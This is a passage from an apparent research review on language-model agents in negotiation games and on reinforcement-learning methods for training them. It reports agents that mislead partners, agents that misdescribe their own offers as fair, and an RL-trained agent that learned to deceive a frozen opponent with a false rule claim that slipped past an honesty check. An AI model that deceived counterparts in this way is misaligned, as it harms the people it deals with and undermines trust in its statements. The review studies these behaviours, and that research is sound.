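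Results from games with different rules suggest that haggling affects whether extra information helps the agent that has it. *Who Should Know What?* includes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one final price. When only the buyers knew everyone's exact values, the sellers' share of the gains fell for all four models tested, and when only the sellers knew, it rose. The informed side gained, as theory predicts, with no opening offers to react to. In the study's two-message sale, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When the seller made the offer, telling it alone both agents' limits raised its gain for all ten models, compared with telling both agents only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten.

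Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested a prediction that assumes the informed agent can make a final offer or profit from holding out. In their game, neither agent can make a final offer. Their result is therefore good evidence that current models waste an informational advantage when they haggle, but weaker evidence that the theory fails where its assumptions hold.

### When full information shrinks the gains

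*Who Should Know What?* varies both agents' information together. Its ten models include newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and each again plays against copies of itself. The prompts tell the agents to pursue only their own gain, so the results show how the models bargain when told to be selfish. With coarse information, agents trading goods learn which good the other prefers, agents in a sale learn whether a profitable price exists, and agents in an auction learn how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs rank. With full information, they learn the exact figures.

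The table shows how results change from coarse to full information. Results for trade and auctions are percentages of the possible gains. Results for the six-message sale are values of the normalised Nash product, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal.

| Model | Trade | Sale | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 → 90.8 | 0.71 → 0.83 | falls |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 → 88.4 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9 → 91.0 |
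| Claude Opus 5.5 | falls | rises | 94.6 → 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 → 85.6 | rises | 93.6 → 92.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | falls | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4 → 62.1 |

In the trading game, models that already did well with coarse information had little left to discover, and they mainly used the exact values to see how much more they could ask for. In one of the study's value profiles, agent A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while agent B values X at 95 and Y at 5. A has two units of X to spare and B has two of Y. If they swap two for two, A gains 20 and B gains 180, for a total of 200. A can instead make an extractive counteroffer of one X for two Y, which raises A's gain to 65 but cuts B's to 85 and the total to 150.

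A can tell that B would accept such a lopsided exchange if it knows the exact values, but not if it knows only that B prefers X. In markets where the second agent had more room for this move, GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the largest possible total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

The label makes A's counteroffer sound worse than it is. The two-for-two swap gives B nine times the gain it gives A, and since the game has no money, B can't compensate A without reducing the total gain. A's counteroffer divides the gains much more evenly and has a higher Nash product, 5,525 against 3,600. The agent that cares less which good it gets has more room to extract, and it also gains less from a full swap. Some of what the study counts as lost welfare therefore results from a fairer split,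 and a designer has to decide beforehand whether to score total welfare or fairness.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 made better proposals once they had the exact values, and both copies of each model gained. In harder games, with ten goods to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models also did better with full information than with coarse information, while GPT-6 Sol's results barely changed. GPT-5.1 captured 63.8% of the possible gains with coarse information and 80.4% with full information.

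The auctions show most clearly how greed can lose deals. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 30. If both know this, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may bid 40, and they lose a deal worth 50. With full information, every model asked for a larger markup over cost as a seller, and nine models bid further below their values as buyers. The losses were largest where the possible gains were largest. Private information can't explain these failures, because both sides knew each other's values and costs. Any price between 30 and 80 would benefit both agents, but they have to name compatible prices without talking, and each aims for the end of the range that favors it.

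Talking lets agents correct such demands. With full information and only two messages, two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.24 on the Nash score among completed sales, because the second agent could only accept or reject the first one's price. With six messages they averaged 0.92. GPT-6 Sol went from 0.06 to 0.83. A short game can therefore make an agent look ruthless when it would have reached a fair price with more turns. Grok 4.7 is an exception, since even with six messages its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when they didn't.

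Conversation also partly makes up for information the experimenter doesn't disclose. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve added 30.6 percentage points to GPT-5.1's gains when the trading agents knew only their own values, compared with 2.8 points when they had full information. The agents evidently share some useful information in their messages, even though their instructions describe every statement as unverified.

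But agents' descriptions of their own offers aren't reliable. In one trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, one copy described its counteroffer as more balanced, although the counteroffer raised that copy's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy was able to object because it knew both sets of values, and they settled on a more even exchange. If the valuations had been private, it couldn't have checked the description.

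### How often agents lie

Liang and Xu's results suggest milder dishonesty than the scores of about 1 out of 4 in the grocery sales. In their game, a buyer with high demand can save money by pretending to have low demand, because the seller then expects the buyer to earn less from the order. They classified the strategy behind each of the buyer's turns. On average, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers, which have nothing to gain from it.

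Miceli-Barone and colleagues score whole conversations, so one misleading remark can lower an otherwise honest agent's score, while Liang and Xu average over turns. If every imitating buyer did so in one turn out of two, about 28% of the negotiations with high-demand buyers would contain some imitation. That would narrow the gap between the two studies' results, but a large gap would remain.

The categories explain more of the difference between the studies, which may hardly disagree about outright lies. On the honesty scale, withholding information scores 2 and an outright lie scores 0. Withholding alone therefore can't bring an average down to 1, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare. Most of the reduction came from statements in between, such as a seller calling a price fair when it is far above the seller's limit. Liang and Xu count something similar separately,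 as a mismatch between public appeals to fairness and self-interested private reasoning.

The incentives also differ. In a grocery sale, each agent gains if the other misjudges its limit. In the supply-chain game, a buyer with low demand wants the seller to know it. Low-demand buyers signalled their type in 64.7% of their turns, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. Averaging over both kinds of buyer would overstate how honest the agents are when honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

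Even the line between a lie and a misleading claim is less firm than the scale suggests. In the salt sale from the table of opening offers, the seller wrote that $0.95 was the lowest price that would cover its cost, when its limit was $0.88. The statement was false by seven cents, yet the judge gave the seller a 1. The banana seller correctly named $1.20 as its minimum and received a 3, although it later wrote that it couldn't quite do $1.40. If the judge often treats small falsehoods this way, outright lies are more common than they appear.

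Most of the difference between the two studies thus seems to come from how they treat misleading claims, and a smaller part from the unit they count. Measuring either effect exactly would require coding the same messages both ways. Useful categories would be false statements about a value, misleading statements, refusals to answer and true disclosures, with a separate rate for agents that had a reason to lie.

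### Which model gets the larger share

When two copies of a model bargain, a large buyer's share can reflect a weak seller rather than a tough buyer. Liang and Xu found that buyers in such games took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, the strongest Qwen model, the buyer took 91%, largely because the seller gave in easily. Qwen3-Max took only 59% to 61% as a buyer against OpenAI's and Google's models, and it kept just 27% as a seller.

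Google's Gemini-3-Pro shows the reverse. Its copies split the surplus almost evenly with each other, but against the other companies' best models it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, more than either rival took in the same role. An even split in self-play doesn't show that a model is fair, because two equally hard bargainers can also end up with equal shares.

The instructions affected the results even more than the company did. The prompts gave both agents discount factors, which set how much a gain shrinks with each round of delay. Buyers got 40% of the surplus when the prompt made the buyer impatient (0.4) and the seller patient (0.9), and 71% when the two were reversed. Theory predicts about 13% and 91%, so the models reacted in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split. A leaning toward even splits would also help explain why informed agents in the grocery sales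 didn't bargain harder. It makes models without special training poor stand-ins for the selfish agents of bargaining theory.

### Knowing whom to distrust

In the games described so far, the agents met only once. In a repeated game, an agent can use what it has learned about its partners, which requires judging them correctly and then acting on that judgement. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* separates these two steps. Five parties negotiate a project with five issues and four options on each, and a proposal passes if at least four parties, including the proposer, accept it. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. There is always a deal that suits the other four, and they can pass it without the fifth party's vote, but only if all four accept it.

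The same parties play 20 such games, and only their trust scores for each other carry over. The main results come from two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. In the main setting, where two of the honest parties were hard bargainers, agents ranked the saboteur below every honest party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game.

In a second setting, which has only one hard bargainer, trust scores raised the agreement rate only when agents also had guidance on using them. Groups of Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached agreement in 45.5% of games without scores. With scores but no guidance, they did so in 35.5% to 45.0% of games, depending on how they had formed the scores. With scores and explicit guidance on taking trust into account in proposals and votes, the range was 58.0% to 68.5%.

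The experimenters then tested whether the guidance helped only by producing better scores. They gave agents with guidance the scores that agents had formed without it. Agreement rose to between 61.5% and 66.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the same scores differently. The guidance did little by itself, as the agreement rate was 49.0% when every party had an identical score of 0.5.

In a common failure, one honest hard bargainer voted against a deal that already met its minimum, hoping for something better. The saboteur also voted against it, and the deal fell one vote short. This happened in around 90% of the failed games in which Gemini-2.5-Flash agents had trust scores and the group included two hard bargainers. The honest agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

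DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games even without trust scores. This left little room for improvement, so the experimenters concentrated on models that failed more often. Guidance helped Gemini-2.5-Flash far less than it helped Grok-4.1-Fast, and it made no significant difference to Gemini's results in the setting with two hard bargainers.

The study gives experimenters a reason not to infer an agent's beliefs from its actions in games with private valuations. An agent that keeps cooperating with a liar may have missed the lie, or noticed it and failed to respond. Experimenters can ask the agent separately for its judgement of its partner, then give it the correct judgement and see whether its play changes. However, the high detection rates are unlikely to carry over to these games, because a saboteur has to vote against deals in public, game after game, while a seller that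 overstates its cost may leave no evidence.

### Bargaining for real people

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the instructions and assigned the values. When people instruct their own agents, the results vary with what they write. Liang and Xu describe a competition, organised by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 participants wrote prompts for agents that played 182,812 negotiations against each other. The organisers identified prompt strategy as a major influence on the results. Imas and colleagues (2025) had different people write prompts for the same model, and the differences between those people appeared in the outcomes and were even larger there.

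A competition of this size can show which instructions work against a wide range of opponents, which a single laboratory prompt can't. It also affects how to interpret the figures from the controlled studies. An honesty score of 1.04 or a buyer's share of 70% describes a model with a particular prompt, and changing the prompt might change the figure more than changing the model would. A designer who wants to draw general conclusions about a model needs several prompts, preferably written by different people. The competition is weaker evidence of how models behave without coaching, because its participants were trying to win.

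Anthropic's Project Deal went further by using real belongings. Before the week-long market in December 2025, the employees told their Claude agents what they wanted, what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate. *Who Should Know What?* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, or about $22 each, and that the employees then handed over the goods. This shows that agents can find a partner, choose what to trade and negotiate a deal that people honour. Most laboratory games leave out the first two steps.

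In Project Deal, the more capable Claude agents also sold for more and bought for less than the weaker ones. Liang and Xu found the same pattern among one company's models, with GPT-5.2 taking a larger share than the smaller GPT-5-mini whichever of them was selling. The pattern did not hold across companies, as the weak selling of Qwen3-Max shows, so Project Deal, which used only Claude, can't show that a better model always gets a better price.

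Its realism also makes honesty harder to score. In a laboratory sale, the seller's limit is exactly 40 because the experimenter set it. Someone selling a used bicycle may tell the agent to accept nothing under $50 and then be happy with $45. If the agent writes that its client won't go below $50, it is repeating its instructions faithfully, even though the statement is untrue. To tell a dishonest agent from one that is mistaken about its client, an experimenter would need to know both what the client told the agent and what the client would have accepted.

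## Turning bargaining outcomes into usable training signals

Reinforcement learning can improve an agent only if some of its attempts score better than others. Many bargaining games give no reward unless the agents agree, so an agent that rarely reaches a deal may play thousands of games and learn very little.

### When every attempt scores zero

Suppose a seller makes four attempts at the chair sale and all of them fail. In the first, the agents are only 2 apart when time runs out. In the second, the seller asks for 500 and never moves. In the third, it loses track of what it is selling, and in the fourth, it accepts a good offer in the wrong format. Each attempt scores 0, so the group average and every advantage are also 0. GRPO therefore leaves the model unchanged, even though the first attempt nearly produced a good deal and the second had no chance of producing one.

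If an agent closes a deal with probability p, all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. At the 6.8% agreement rate that Liao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, 75% of groups of four and 57% of groups of eight would contain no deal. A group with one deal is more useful, but training can favour good prices over bad ones only when several attempts in a group succeed. If three attempts fail and the fourth sells the chair for 41, that sale gets the only positive advantage, even though it earned just 1.

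One remedy is to start with an agent that already closes some deals. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained agents in six negotiation games and found that the starting model had to reach enough agreements to provide a useful signal. If a model almost always walks away, they suggest better prompts or training it on example conversations first.

Another idea is to penalise failure. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. The seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal. The penalty doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because four scores of −0.3 are as uninformative as four zeros. They also deducted up to 0.05 for replies that the program couldn't read and up to 0.05 for talks that ran past nine of the twelve rounds.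 But every failed negotiation lasts all twelve rounds, so only the format penalty can differ within a group of failures, which can teach the seller to write valid replies but not to bargain.

The no-deal penalty mainly makes the seller more cautious. Suppose it can take a certain reward of 0.5 or hold out for 0.7. If the reward for failure were 0, holding out would be worthwhile when it succeeds more than 71% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time.

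### Paying the agents in every round

The designer can also change the game so that every round produces a reward. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* modified Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, in which agents received nothing without an agreement. It made the values public, had both agents submit a single offer simultaneously, and gave a reward every round by dividing each item in proportion to the two claims whenever they together exceeded the supply.

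Suppose the other agent claims all 5 units of an item, and the learning agent claims 5, 4, 2 and 0 in four attempts. It receives 50%, 44%, 29% and 0% of the item, so the group now contains four different returns. It also matters that the rules divide the item in proportion to claims only when the claims exceed the supply. If they always did so, two claims of 1 would have the same result as two claims of 5, and agents would neither gain nor lose by lowering their claims together. With the condition, two claims of 1 leave 3 of the 5 units unused.

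Trust-and-Split keeps the constant reward but brings back communication and hidden information. Agents that lie, misunderstand each other or send nonsense still receive a payoff as long as they submit valid claims.

Under this split rule, which divides the goods in proportion to the claims, neither agent can use refusal as a threat, so an agent never learns during training that asking for too much can leave it with nothing. If both agents claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one. They average 27.5 each per round, and neither could earn more in that round by claiming less. In Deal or No Deal, the same pair would score zero and have a strong reason to compromise. The split rule makes learning easier, but it lets training settle on both agents claiming everything and stay there. An agent trained this way also gets no practice in deciding when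 to walk away.

A designer who needs both could begin with the split rule and switch to required agreement once the agents can communicate their values and submit valid claims. The designer would need to test the switch separately, because behavior learned under the first rule may not persist under the second.

### Separating skill from the luck of the draw

Even with a reward in every round, the draw of values can hide what the agent did well. Suppose two agents cooperate in Trust-and-Split. The one with the winning hand claims all ten coins and earns 100, while the other claims nothing and earns 0. The average across both hands is 50. Against that average, the agent with the losing hand has an advantage of −50, even though claiming nothing maximized the pair's combined reward. If it had claimed everything as well, it would have earned 5, for an advantage of −45. Its choice therefore changed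 its reward by 5 points, compared with a 100-point difference due to the draw.

This luck does not bias training in the long run. Greedy claims from a losing hand also get large negative scores, so over enough games the effect of the hand cancels out and the difference between the claims remains. But this takes many games. If each hand were an independent coin flip, a perfectly cooperative agent would earn 500 on average over ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 158. Two greedy agents would average 275 each, so one standard deviation of luck is about 70% of the 225-point difference between cooperation and greed. Piche and colleagues used a batch size of only 64 in this game.

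Their solution is to compare games in which the agents had the same luck. They choose several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine everything the environment draws at random, and play K complete games from each. All K games then have the same hands in the same rounds. The models still choose their words at random, so the games turn out differently. The advantage of game k is its return minus the average return of the other games in the group:

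A_k = G_k − (sum of the other K − 1 returns) / (K − 1)

Four games with returns of 100, 50, 50 and 0 give these advantages:

| Return | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | +66.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 66.7 | −66.7 |

Subtracting the ordinary group average of 50 would give +50, 0, 0 and −50. These are always (K − 1)/K times the figures in the table, so leaving out a game's own return changes the size of the update but not its direction. The shared seed is the important part. If four one-round games all give the agent the losing hand, and it claims nothing in two and everything in the other two, the returns are 0, 0, 5 and 5. Claiming nothing then has an advantage of −3.3 instead of −50. In a longer game, even a modest reward from a partner that reciprocates can outweigh this disadvantage.

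The calculation for each turn uses only the rewards from that turn to the end of the game. A message in round eight therefore gets no credit for coins the agent won in round two.

Shared seeds work only if the games draw their random numbers in the same order. If a malformed reply makes one game use an extra random number, all its later hands may differ from those in the rest of the group, so the logged hands are worth checking directly.

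### Why not resample every turn?

Reproducing GRPO's group comparison exactly in a negotiation would mean stopping at each turn, trying several replies, and playing each one to the end. In Trust-and-Split an agent makes two decisions per round, a message and a claim, so it has 20 decision points in a ten-round game. Scoring one game with four continuations from every point would take as much play as 42 full games. With a shared seed, four full games are enough to score all four at every turn. The savings matter because one Trust-and-Split training run already takes Piche and colleagues about 48 hours on a single H100 GPU.

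Comparing games that share a seed becomes less exact as their conversations diverge. Suppose that by round seven, the agents are cooperating in two of four games, and the learning agent will earn another 200 in each. In the other two, the agents are retaliating against each other. The learning agent makes a conciliatory claim in one of these and goes on to earn 120, while in the other it keeps retaliating and earns 100. The baseline for the conciliatory claim is the average of the other three games, (200 + 200 + 100)/3 = 167, so the claim's advantage is −47, even though it earned 20 more than continued retaliation did. Such errors average out over many groups, because the other games do not depend on the claim being scored, but they add noise in the situations where agents could learn to repair trust. Sharing a seed also does not fix what the other agent says, so the learning agent may earn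 more in one game because its partner happened to be more generous.

Jiang and colleagues compare replies from the same point in a conversation without playing on. They log complete conversations and train a second model to predict the return that will follow a given reply. GRPO then compares several replies to the same message, using the predictions as rewards. In Deal or No Deal, the agents scored 0.70 on new games, compared with 0.52 before training and 0.58 for GRPO that ignored later turns. (A score of 1 is half the maximum points in an immediate deal, and each extra turn reduces the score by 10%.)

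Predictions can also be unreliable. If an agent nearly always writes the same thing, the second model has little data on other replies and may badly misjudge a new one. Piche and colleagues avoided learned predictions because value networks have often been unstable in language-model training. Jiang and colleagues' results partly support this concern, since a standard method with a learned value network scored only 0.51 in the same game, no better than the untrained model. Their own method faced a fixed opponent. If the opponent were learning too, predictions based on earlier conversations would go out of date.

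### How much the shared-seed baseline helps

Piche and colleagues tested the baseline by removing it from their training method and changing nothing else. Agents in Trust-and-Split averaged 41.3 points per round (± 8.1) with the baseline and 27.0 (± 1.0) without it. Full cooperation would earn about 50.

Each version was trained only three times. In the main experiments, two of eight runs of the full method ended in greedy play, so a single run can fail for other reasons. But the small spread suggests that all three runs without the baseline failed, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if a quarter of runs failed regardless of the baseline. The evidence that the baseline matters in this game is therefore fairly good, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

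Results from their other games fit the explanation. The prisoner's dilemma has no random draws, so all games effectively share a seed and the two versions are the same. In Split No-Comm, the item-division game with public values, removing the baseline lowered the average only from 111.4 to 108.3, far less than the spread between runs. The values change every round, but the goods are always worth the same in total to both agents, so neither gets a much luckier draw. The baseline may also matter more here than in ordinary own-profit training, because Advantage Alignment multiplies the two agents' advantages together, including any errors in them.

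Average reward can also be misleading. Piche and colleagues report that the agents without the baseline had stalled near their untrained behaviour, yet their average of 27.0 is close to the 27.5 that two fully greedy agents earn. An experimenter has to look at what agents claimed with each hand to tell whether they learned greed or learned nothing.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

When goods differ widely in price, training on raw profit gives the most expensive ones the most influence. The full dataset of Miceli-Barone and colleagues has four price tiers, each covering a different order of magnitude. An extra tenth of the surplus might be worth 10 cents on a bag of rice and $100 on a used car, so the car would count a thousand times as much.

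Dividing profit by the surplus removes this difference. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's share of the surplus as part of the reward for language models that haggle over consumer goods. This share can mislead when there is nothing to gain from trade. If the seller's cost is 40, the buyer's value is 30 and they trade at 35, both lose 5. The usual formula for the seller's share gives (35 − 40)/(30 − 40) = 0.5, the same as an even split of a positive surplus. For such pairs, profit needs to be divided by something else, such as the list price.

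Tabacof and Joglekar instead score each agent's result on a scale from its worst possible contract to its best. This works well for an agent that pursues its own gain, but it can distort the measurement of welfare. Suppose all the goods together are worth 100 points to A and 10 to B, and the lamp alone is worth 60 to A and 8 to B. Raw welfare is higher if A gets the lamp, but the sum of the scaled scores is higher if B does.

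GRPO often also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bergemann and colleagues do this, adding 0.0001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero when the rewards are identical. However, this scaling can turn tiny differences in reward into large differences in advantage. An agent in their setup can earn up to 1.5 points for valid and consistent behaviour and 1 for its share of the surplus. If four negotiations failed, with three scoring 1.5 and the fourth scoring 1.45 because a tenth of its messages had the wrong format, the fourth would get an advantage of −1.72. If the first three had instead earned 80% of the surplus and the fourth had failed with a score of 1.5, its advantage would be −1.73. Training would therefore penalise a minor formatting error almost as heavily as a failed negotiation. Piche and colleagues avoid this by dividing the rewards in Trust-and-Split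 by a fixed 100.

Replacing rewards with ranks protects training against extreme results. Suppose a seller's four attempts earn 5, 15, 2,000 and 0, and the 2,000 came from a buyer's absurd mistake. The average is 505, so the attempt that earned 15 looks almost as bad as the one that earned nothing. With ranks, it comes second and gets a positive advantage. But ranks also change the agent's objective. A strategy that earns 11 in 60% of games and nothing in the rest averages 6.6, yet it usually outranks one that always earns 10. The ranking must also compare an agent's attempts only with each other. Rewarding the agent for doing better than its opponent would turn the game into a contest in which helping the other side can never increase the agent's reward.

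### From a turn's score to its words

A language model produces tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trainer has to decide how much credit each one gets. Piche and colleagues give every token in a turn the full credit for that turn. If an agent writes "I have rock, so give me all the coins" and the round goes well, training reinforces the honest disclosure and the demand equally. They also average over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long messages more weight than short ones. Bergemann and colleagues spread one score over a whole negotiation, so a bluff at the start shares the credit with the acceptance at the end. They average within each negotiation first, so long negotiations get no more weight than short ones.

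All three setups that train with GRPO over full games also penalize drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty's strength is 0.001 in Trust-and-Split, 0.04 in Tabacof and Joglekar's study, and 0.05 for Bergemann and colleagues' smaller model, although these figures aren't directly comparable because the rewards differ in scale. The penalty helps keep the text readable, and it can also preserve honesty or generosity that the reward alone would have trained away. An agent that remains honest under a strong penalty may not have changed much, so a designer who wants to know what the reward encourages should repeat the run with a weaker penalty.

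Reminding an agent of its own values at each turn can reduce another source of noise, which is forgetting. A seller that has forgotten its cost by round eight may get a poor return even if its strategy was sound. Tabacof and Joglekar use a similar aid, a running ledger of all the terms proposed so far. Reminders must stay private, and they add tokens. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, each round already adds about 1,100 tokens, and a ten-round negotiation can approach the limit of 16,000. Reminders also won't help an agent that knows its values and accepts a loss anyway, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *Who Should Know What?*. Agents trained with reminders also need to be tested without them.

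### Deals that should not count

If a program has to guess from ordinary text whether two agents have agreed, an agent may earn rewards just by writing that they have. Jiang and colleagues guard against this in their item-division games. An agent must list what is "mine" and "theirs" in a fixed format, and the deal closes only when the other agent explicitly accepts. Tabacof and Joglekar ignore any new terms that arrive with an acceptance, so an agent can't accept a contract and improve it in the same move.

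Loss-making deals need a clear penalty. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, a seller gets no surplus reward whether it refuses to sell below cost or accepts a loss. They argue that this pushes agents toward closing deals, since a deal sometimes earns a reward and is never penalized. In cases with nothing to gain from a deal, imitation training had cut the smaller seller's rate of loss-making deals against GPT-4.1 from 4% to 0.5%. Reinforcement learning raised it back to 4%, and to 6.5% against a model the seller had not trained with. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

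The argument doesn't explain all their results, though. After imitation training, the smaller model closed 69.8% of profitable deals as a buyer against GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in them. After reinforcement learning, it closed the same 69.8% but took only 20.4% of the surplus. A push to close more deals can't account for a lower share at the same deal rate. Perhaps the points for valid format and consistency, which make up most of the possible reward, had too much influence. Bergemann and colleagues propose explicitly penalizing loss-making deals and training agents to respect their limits before rewarding profit, but have tested neither.

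Discarding negotiations that run out of space would leave mostly short conversations in the training data. Bergemann and colleagues instead keep these negotiations as failures with zero reward. They end each one with a filler token that the model almost never produces, so that the forced ending hardly affects the model's normal vocabulary.

### Signs that a run is failing

In Piche and colleagues' failed runs, the software that generates text and the software that updates the model eventually assigned different probabilities to the same tokens, when these should have been nearly identical. As the probabilities drifted apart, the updates became unreliable, the language deteriorated, and the agents stopped following the required format. Each invalid reply had to be regenerated, which slowed the run. A growing number of retries is therefore an early warning, even if the average reward still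 looks normal.

A sudden rise in entropy, a measure of how random the model's choice of words is, can also signal failure. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, entropy rose sharply after about 400 steps in all three runs and the output became malformed. Too little variation can be a warning too. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, training became unstable when the agents' claims bunched at the maximum, and the experimenters had to use an earlier saved version of each agent instead of the final one.

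Tabacof and Joglekar set four checks in advance. The deal rate should hold steady while the seller's payoff rises, unreadable replies should not increase, negotiations should end before the round limit, and people should read transcripts from every trained agent. Reading transcripts is especially useful because an agent can score higher while behaving strangely. Their smallest seller, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, scored 0.05 above its untrained version. But 91.6% of its turns included fragments of the hidden action format in the message, and more than half began with "I appreciate". Most of its gain came against the test buyer from the same model family as its training partners.

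A reward curve can be flat even when the game gives a good signal. At the standard learning rate, the same small model had gained only 0.001, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that it was too small to learn. At three times that rate and with about half as many training steps, it scored 0.036 higher and passed all four checks.

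## What agents learn when each is trained on its own profit

With a usable training signal, agents learn to earn more for themselves, but how they do it depends heavily on the opponent. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained against copies of themselves became greedy but kept telling the truth, while an agent trained against a fixed model learned to mislead it. In price haggling, training on own profit can produce a tough but competent representative, or one that demands so much that deals fail.

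### Greedy but truthful

Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. All of the models lost whatever cooperative norms they had from earlier training and ended up playing greedily in Trust-and-Split, Split No-Comm and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than two purely selfish players would, then drifted down to that level. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy pairs before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play.

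The best-documented case is Qwen-2.5-7B. All eight of its runs in Trust-and-Split finished at 27.5 points per round, exactly what two agents average if both always claim every coin. Full cooperation would have earned them 50. In three further runs, the agents also played against earlier copies of themselves but averaged only 29.0, so more varied opponents made little difference.

The agents learned to be greedy even when they had full information. In Split No-Comm, where both agents see all the values, they claimed the maximum of every item, including items worth ten times as much to the other agent. They earned 82.5 per round, about 65% of what full cooperation would have given them.

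In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their true hands and then both claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing. Against an opponent that always claims ten, an agent that claims x coins receives 10x/(x + 10) of them, so it does best by claiming ten as well. That gets it five coins, worth 50 in total if it holds the winning hand and 5 if it doesn't. Saying "paper" while holding scissors changes neither the opponent's claim nor the coins' value. Telling the truth gains nothing either, so training on this reward favors neither honesty nor lying. The agents' honesty is probably left over from the original model, and it is weak evidence of how they would treat a partner that acts on their messages.

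Suppose a partner believes every message, claims all ten coins when it thinks it has the winning hand, and otherwise claims none. An agent that tells the truth but always claims all ten coins averages 52.5 points per round against this partner, and the partner averages 25. If the agent also convinces the partner every round that the agent has the winning hand, the agent averages 55 and the partner gets nothing. Lying therefore raises the agent's average by only 2.5 points but lowers the partner's by 25.

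Piche and colleagues paired their greedy agents with cooperative ones trained on the sum of both payoffs. The greedy agents averaged 50.6 and the cooperative agents 17.5. If the greedy agents had claimed every coin but told the truth about their hands, the cooperative agents could have averaged 25, so the cooperative agents must sometimes have claimed too few coins while holding the winning hand. The payoffs don't show whether the greedy agents misled them or the two misunderstood each other because they had never trained together.

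### When excessive demands fail

Agents trained through self-play to raise their own scores don't always become greedy. In 2024, Liao, Tomlin and Klein had GPT-3.5 play Deal or No Deal against a copy of itself, kept the games with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process. They did this separately for cooperative, semi-competitive and strictly competitive objectives. Scores in self-play rose 14- to 17-fold, and the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the original model when they played with people.

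Much of this improvement probably came from learning to complete games with a valid agreement. The original model reached one in only 6.8% of games, so agreeing every time would multiply its score by almost 15 even if the deals got no better. Under the strictly competitive objective, the two copies' scores always add up to zero, so improvement can show only in games against other opponents.

The semi-competitive objective scored each player only on its own points, as in Trust-and-Split. But games in which both players claimed everything scored zero, so they never became examples to imitate. The collapse into greed in Trust-and-Split may therefore be partly due to its split rule, under which no demand can make a deal fail. The training methods also differed, so isolating the effect of the split rule would require using the same method under both rules.

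### Misleading an opponent that never learns

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen-2.5-7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they froze and ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to gain at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, also at low reasoning effort, the exploitation began after about 150 steps. The GPT-OSS-120B result averages three training runs, but the GPT-5 nano result comes from only one because of cost and limits on access. That run took about 56 hours on one GPU and $300 in fees.

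The learner's messages changed too. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the learner held scissors, and both knew it. The learner falsely wrote that scissors beats rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to the learner, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and GPT-5 nano accepted a similar false claim.

If the opponent gives up all its coins in such a round, the learner's payoff rises from 5 to 10 and the opponent's falls from 50 to 0. Most of the learner's extra payoff must therefore come from greed in rounds where the opponent leaves it coins anyway, so its rising reward isn't good evidence of deception. The evidence for deception is in the dialogues, but Piche and colleagues report only that the learner "sometimes" misstated which hand wins. A small model might also get the rule wrong by accident, and training would then reinforce the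 mistake whenever it raised the learner's payoff. Counting how many errors favour each player would help distinguish deception from confusion, because honest mistakes should favour the opponent about as often as the learner.

The game's main safeguard also fails to catch the false claim. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, which exposes an agent that lied about its own hand. This learner reported its hand truthfully but lied about the rules, so a program that compares stated hands with real ones would give it a perfect honesty score.

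Anyone who knows rock-paper-scissors could have checked the claim immediately, unlike a seller's claim about its costs. In the example Piche and colleagues show, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider that the other agent might be deceiving it. More reasoning might stop the trick from working, so the result doesn't show that larger models are exploitable in general.

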